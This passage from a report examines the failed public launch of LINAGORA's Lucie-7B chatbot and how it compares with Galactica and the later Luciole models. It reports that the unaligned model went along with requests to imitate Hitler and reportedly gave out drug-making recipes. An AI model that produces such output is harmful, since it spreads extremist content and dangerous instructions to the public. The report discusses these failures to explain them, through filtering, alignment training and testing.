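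It is unclear whether Lucie had any place at the summit. The Franco-British Council (2025) still listed LINAGORA's Zapolsky on a panel at a seminar held in the economy ministry on 5 February as a prelude to the summit. France 2030 had its own display, and info.gouv.fr's *France 2030 : découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (2025) announced presentations by 35 projects that had started in November, but these belonged to a different programme from the one that funded Lucie's development.

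Lucie would have suited the official message rather well. Bouverot had told the deputies that France wanted a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese, with open-source models that were smaller, used less energy and served specific purposes. Lucie-7B was small and open, and it was to be used next in education. Gouvert and colleagues estimated that training it emitted about 13 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 390 tonnes for a Llama 3 model of similar size, partly because French electricity is mostly nuclear. Yet when Bouverot answered Chikirou, her examples of French open-source work were Mistral, the research laboratory Kyutai, Bloom and Hugging Face, not Lucie.

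By the end of the week the mood had turned. In *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*, Coffey described for RFI a country staking its claim as an AI powerhouse. Macron had announced a great deal of investment and Mistral had an app, though nobody had built a much better French model in the 17 days since lucie.chat closed. When the foreign affairs committee met again in March, the opening account recorded by the Assemblée nationale went from Stargate to DeepSeek to the 109 billion euros of investment, as evidence that France and Europe could keep up.

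Others were less reassured. The Assemblée nationale's *3e séance du mardi 4 mars 2025* (2025) records a debate in which Bernard Benhamou of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, which campaigns for digital sovereignty, said that 80 per cent of the technology Europeans used came from outside Europe. He supported open source but warned deputies against thinking that something was good because it was small. He argued that Europe also needed giants and was very far from having them.

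### Sovereign AI in late 2026

Mistral raised 3 billion euros on 8 September 2026, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral AI's own announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, gives a valuation of more than 21 billion, over three times the company's value at the time of the summit. It calls the round the largest ever for a European technology company and counts more than 125 large businesses as customers, including Airbus and the bank HSBC.

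The state is a customer, an investor and a funder in this market. The government is ordering its own assistant for public employees, and Bpifrance, which handles the grant for Lucie's development, invested in Mistral's funding round. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round.

France 2030 also still supports AI projects through competitions. It pays the winners of its "Pionniers de l'IA" ("AI pioneers") awards in stages, which in principle lets the state stop funding a project that falls behind. Staged payment would answer part of Tivoli's complaint about how the state supervises such projects, but it is common in research funding, and nothing links these awards to Lucie. Nothing links Mistral's growth to Lucie either, since it was well under way before lucie.chat opened.

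The meaning of "sovereign" has since shifted. Samsung, a South Korean company, led Mistral's latest round, and American funds took part, as did Nvidia, whose chips Mistral uses. If sovereignty means independence from foreign suppliers, these ties are hard to reconcile with it. Mistral avoids this problem by defining sovereignty as a customer's control over its own data, models, computing and finished systems. Under that definition, a London bank can buy sovereign AI from a French company with a Korean lead investor. A model's nationality therefore matters much less than it did to the people who dressed Lucie in a tricolour shawl.

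## What the case shows about releasing an unfinished model

LINAGORA admitted that it had released Lucie too early, and few people disagreed. The model's worst answers had more to do with a shortage of mathematical text and the lack of alignment training and safety filtering than with the amount of pretraining. More pretraining would probably have helped somewhat, but Lucie-7B had already been trained on more text than Llama 2.

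### Where the errors came from

The weakness in mathematics is the easiest to trace because the developers measured it as they went along. GSM8K is a set of school word problems in English, each of which takes a few steps of arithmetic. Gouvert and colleagues reported Lucie-7B's score after each of the three phases of pretraining that Lorré describes:

| Phase | Text processed | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
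| Main pretraining | 3.1 trillion tokens | 8.4% |
| Context extension, so that the model could handle longer passages | 5 billion tokens | 6.7% |
| Annealing, on high-quality text with a focus on mathematics | 5 billion tokens | 23.5% |

The test has 1,319 problems, so the small fall in the middle amounts to about 22 of them and could be chance, but the rise at the end is much too large to be. Annealing more than tripled the score with about one six-hundredth as much text as the main phase. Some of the gain may come from the smaller and smaller adjustments developers make to the model during annealing, which often improve scores on their own. Still, the result suggests that Lucie had needed more mathematics in its training text rather than more text overall.

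Even after annealing, the model failed about three in four problems, so its wrong answer to 5 × (3 + 2) should not have surprised anyone who had seen that figure.

The developers did not design the first chat version, Lucie-7B-Instruct, to fix this. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct*, they trained it mainly on examples produced by ChatGPT and Gemma, a Google model. They did not optimise it for mathematics or train it to write code. They filtered the examples by language and removed any in which the assistant called itself ChatGPT, Gemma or Llama. The card mentions no filter for wrong or dangerous answers.

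Examples like these mostly show an assistant doing what the user asks and rarely show it objecting. That probably explains why Lucie went along with questions about cow's eggs and requests to speak as Hitler.

LINAGORA soon replaced this version with Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1, which raised the GSM8K score by nearly 20 more points, about as much as annealing had. The European Open Source AI Index dates the release of v1.1 to February 2025, so LINAGORA could have put a noticeably better chatbot online by waiting a few weeks, though it would still have failed more than half of the GSM8K problems. Lorré's March slide on the results is headed "Instruction Tuning (the start…)".

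It is unclear which version lucie.chat ran. LINAGORA's phrase "raw model" could mean the pretrained Lucie-7B, but the company also said that instruction tuning was partly complete. A member of the OpenLLM-France community later wrote that visitors had used a model with "light instruction tuning". That description does not identify the version, because Hunter (2025), in *OpenLLM France*, used almost the same words for v1.1. The dates make the first chat version the most likely candidate.

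### The shortage of French data

Sugy reported the excuse that Lucie had only open data in French, but some of its data was in other languages and some was not open. The first chat version was trained partly on the output of ChatGPT, a closed model, and Hunter told the Grenoble audience that some of Lucie's data had licences that prohibit commercial use. The developers avoided such data for their next models.

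A better version of this excuse is that good French text is scarce. Hunter counted about 500 billion tokens of French web text worth using and about 225 billion from other sources, nearly all of it from scanned documents. Together, these amount to less than a quarter of the tokens Lucie-7B processed. By Lorré's figures, Lucie's collection was 40 per cent French and 26 per cent English. The developers repeated some of the English text to balance the two. Hunter found even less French data for instruction tuning and alignment, and less of it was open.

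This could explain clumsy French or gaps in Lucie's knowledge, but not the Hitler impression. It also does not explain the arithmetic errors, because sums have the same answers in either language.

### Publishing a model and opening a chat site

LINAGORA made several decisions in releasing Lucie, though commentary often treated them as one. It published the model and its data, opened a chat site to everyone, gave visitors too little warning, and did too little to stop bad answers from reaching them. It could have published the model and data without making any of the other choices.

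People who download a language model usually have some idea of what they are getting, and they can find its faults and may fix them. Releasing a model for download carries a risk of misuse, because nobody can withdraw the copies, but stronger models were already free to download. A chat site, by contrast, is open to anyone with a browser, and each answer appears under the developer's name.

In the Hugging Face discussion *Misunderstandings of press about this model*, the user ParisNeo, who had run Lucie at home but had never seen lucie.chat, asked why the press had been so harsh. ParisNeo likewise thought that sharing an unready model with academics was fine. "Just keep it away from the public and let's talk technical details," ParisNeo wrote, arguing that the public was used to much larger models and would inevitably be disappointed.

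A member of the community agreed fully with ParisNeo, saying that visitors had assumed the project was finished when the work on alignment was only beginning. The same member also hoped to put the site back up soon to collect alignment data, which is hard to reconcile with agreeing that the public should not have seen it.

The work was just beginning when lucie.chat opened. Lorré's slides date the kick-off of the OpenLLM-France project to 21 January 2025, two days earlier. They also give a figure of 10.5 million euros, presumably the project's whole budget rather than the state's share.

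A clear warning on the site would have changed what visitors expected, but not Lucie's answers. A filter, which is a separate program that checks a request or an answer before anything reaches the user, could have blocked the imitation of Hitler and probably the recipes for making drugs that some users reportedly obtained. It would not have stopped Lucie from wrongly answering 17 to an arithmetic question, because that answer contains nothing harmful to detect. The usual remedy for arithmetic errors is to connect the model to a calculator, which Lorré listed under future work.

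A private test would almost certainly have caught Lucie's arithmetic errors. If Lucie got only one simple question in twenty wrong, the chance that a hundred independent test questions would reveal no errors is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Testers who tried to provoke the model would also soon have found that it imitated Hitler. But they might never have thought to ask about cow's eggs, because thousands of strangers competing to be funny will think of things that a few dozen colleagues won't.

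However, LINAGORA already knew that Lucie's reasoning was poor. A private test of that reasoning would have given the company better examples of a problem it had chosen to accept. Testing outsiders' reactions would have been more useful. Twenty teachers who had read the publicity and then spent an hour with Lucie could have told the company that the chatbot did not match the publicity.

### The precedent of Galactica

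Meta had made a similar mistake a little over two years earlier. On 15 November 2022 it opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew it two days later. Galactica's largest version had 120 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as Lucie-7B. Meta had trained it on millions of scientific papers and other reference texts, and advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Users quickly got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including a history of bears in space. Scientists worried more about plausible false papers, some of which Galactica attributed to real researchers.

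Meta's money and Galactica's size did not prevent this, which counts against the idea that Lucie failed because it was small or French. Meta left the model available for researchers to download, as LINAGORA later did with Lucie-7B, so in both cases only the public site proved untenable.

Unlike Lucie's site, Meta's warned users that the output might be unreliable and that language models generate false information. The warning did not save Meta's release, probably because the advertising had contradicted it.

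OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica. ChatGPT also invented facts and got sums wrong, and people posted those errors. But it had been through alignment training and often refused offensive requests, and OpenAI called it a research preview. It stayed online and became very popular. One success and two failures are too few cases to show which of these differences mattered most, and ChatGPT was also a better chatbot than Lucie.

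### The lessons people drew

ParisNeo asked why anyone would release a chat service before finishing its alignment. Another community member in the discussion similarly blamed the failure on a lack of training after pretraining, and suggested direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, developers give the model pairs of answers to the same request and adjust it to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

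An outside developer soon tried alignment training on Lucie. *Lucie-7B-Instruct-DPO-v1.1* (2025) is a version of v1.1 trained on pairs of French answers. The training mainly improved its score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning with problems such as murder mysteries. The model scored 2.34 per cent on the hardest category of a set of competition mathematics problems. These tests don't measure tact or the ability to refuse, where alignment training should help most, so the experiment provides little evidence about the Hitler problem. The results do suggest that alignment training alone would not have taught Lucie to do arithmetic.

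LINAGORA opened the site partly because it lacked the data to finish aligning Lucie first. But besides a log of questions, a developer needs people to write good answers or choose between bad ones, which Hunter notes is expensive. The questions about cow's eggs could have helped teach Lucie to object to nonsense if LINAGORA had had people to write the objections. It could have started with a few hundred volunteers from its own community, which had over a thousand members.

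At Grenoble, Hunter advised other open-source developers to start by communicating well about their projects. She said those building a French foundation model (a general model for others to adapt) should warn everyone that it was not a French ChatGPT.

This is good advice, and following it in January would have saved LINAGORA a lot of trouble, but the Galactica case shows its limits. A label works if it is consistent with everything else the developer publishes. LINAGORA could have put "research demonstration" at the top of every page and still disappointed people who had read about a trustworthy competitor to ChatGPT. A label also doesn't excuse harmful output, such as a drug recipe, which the user still has regardless of how the model was labeled.

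Sabatou was more forgiving of early mistakes. Open-source developers often publish early and let other people find the faults, and Lucie benefited from this when an outside developer downloaded v1.1 and trained a DPO version of it. That is a reason to publish the model, but not to open lucie.chat to the public, because the developer did not need the chatbot and the visitors who found its errors could not fix them.

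The download figures also suggest that Lucie's natural audience was technical. Maudet reported that people had downloaded the training dataset ten times more than the model, and hardly anyone who wants a chatbot downloads a training dataset. The counts on OpenLLM-France's *Lucie LLM* page in August 2026, which appear to be monthly downloads, were about 4,110 for the dataset and 835 for Lucie-7B, a ratio of five to one. Adding v1.1 and another chat version, with about 700 downloads each, brings the ratio below two to one. Automated programs can inflate such counts by downloading the same files many times, but the dataset was still the most downloaded item by some distance.

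LINAGORA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about whom to address. In the summer of 2025, Maudet offered a talk about Lucie to DebConf, the annual conference of developers of the free operating system Debian. The talk presented Lucie as a model they could "build, hack and trust", and its title was written as a command for installing software. These developers were far more likely to know what a seven-billion-parameter model can do.

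### What LINAGORA did next

Maudet had promised a private test and then a public relaunch. In March 2025 Lorré still planned to gather community feedback through an "open test platform" and then improve the model through rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and developers reward the good ones. It is unclear whether the private test took place, and there is no sign that lucie.chat reopened. In August 2026 the project's website, OpenLLM France, offered models to download but did not mention a public chat site. In November the product menu on LINAGORA's website listed its office tools and transcription software, but not Lucie.

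The company and its partners focused on the Luciole models, which have 1, 8 and 23 billion parameters. They trained them on about 5 trillion tokens, with separate phases for mathematics and reasoning, and added Portuguese, Dutch and Arabic. For the two larger models, they used the kind of lower-precision arithmetic that had helped DeepSeek save computing time.

OpenLLM-France also gave its Luciole models the alignment training that Lucie had lacked. Its *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes three stages. The developers trained the model first on 2.6 million examples that included written-out reasoning, then on 2.1 million without it, and finally on 284,000 examples using direct preference optimization (DPO). The smallest Luciole model went through the same stages, according to the *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Instruct-1.1*.

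The developers describe the 8-billion-parameter model's limits in its card, so people did not have to learn about them from screenshots. They warn that the model makes up false answers, that it needs more training for mathematics and code, and that companies should test it thoroughly before using it. They report that it performs about as well as other open-source models of its size.

With Luciole, the developers gave up some of Lucie's principles in exchange, at least for now. The training text for the 8-billion-parameter base model was 41.9 per cent English and 30.4 per cent French, rather than an equal split, according to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base*. The data for instruction tuning and alignment was almost entirely English, and the developers had not yet published it when they released the chat version. That version still follows instructions in French better than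 most comparable open models, which the developers attribute to the French in its pretraining. They plan to use more French in later versions.

It is unclear whether LINAGORA needed lucie.chat. The team aligned a model without a public site to collect conversations, but mostly in English. A month of French conversations in 2025 might have helped align it in French, if people had used the site to help improve the model rather than to make fun of it.

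The work on education is harder to assess. The ministry had told teachers to expect an adapted Lucie during 2025. Hunter's slides list adaptation for education among the new models' features, and the project's website describes work with teachers on classroom tools and the risks of AI. But the site names no finished tool or school that uses one. The grant was due to end in August 2026, and by late that year there was no sign that Lucie or Luciole had reached French classrooms.
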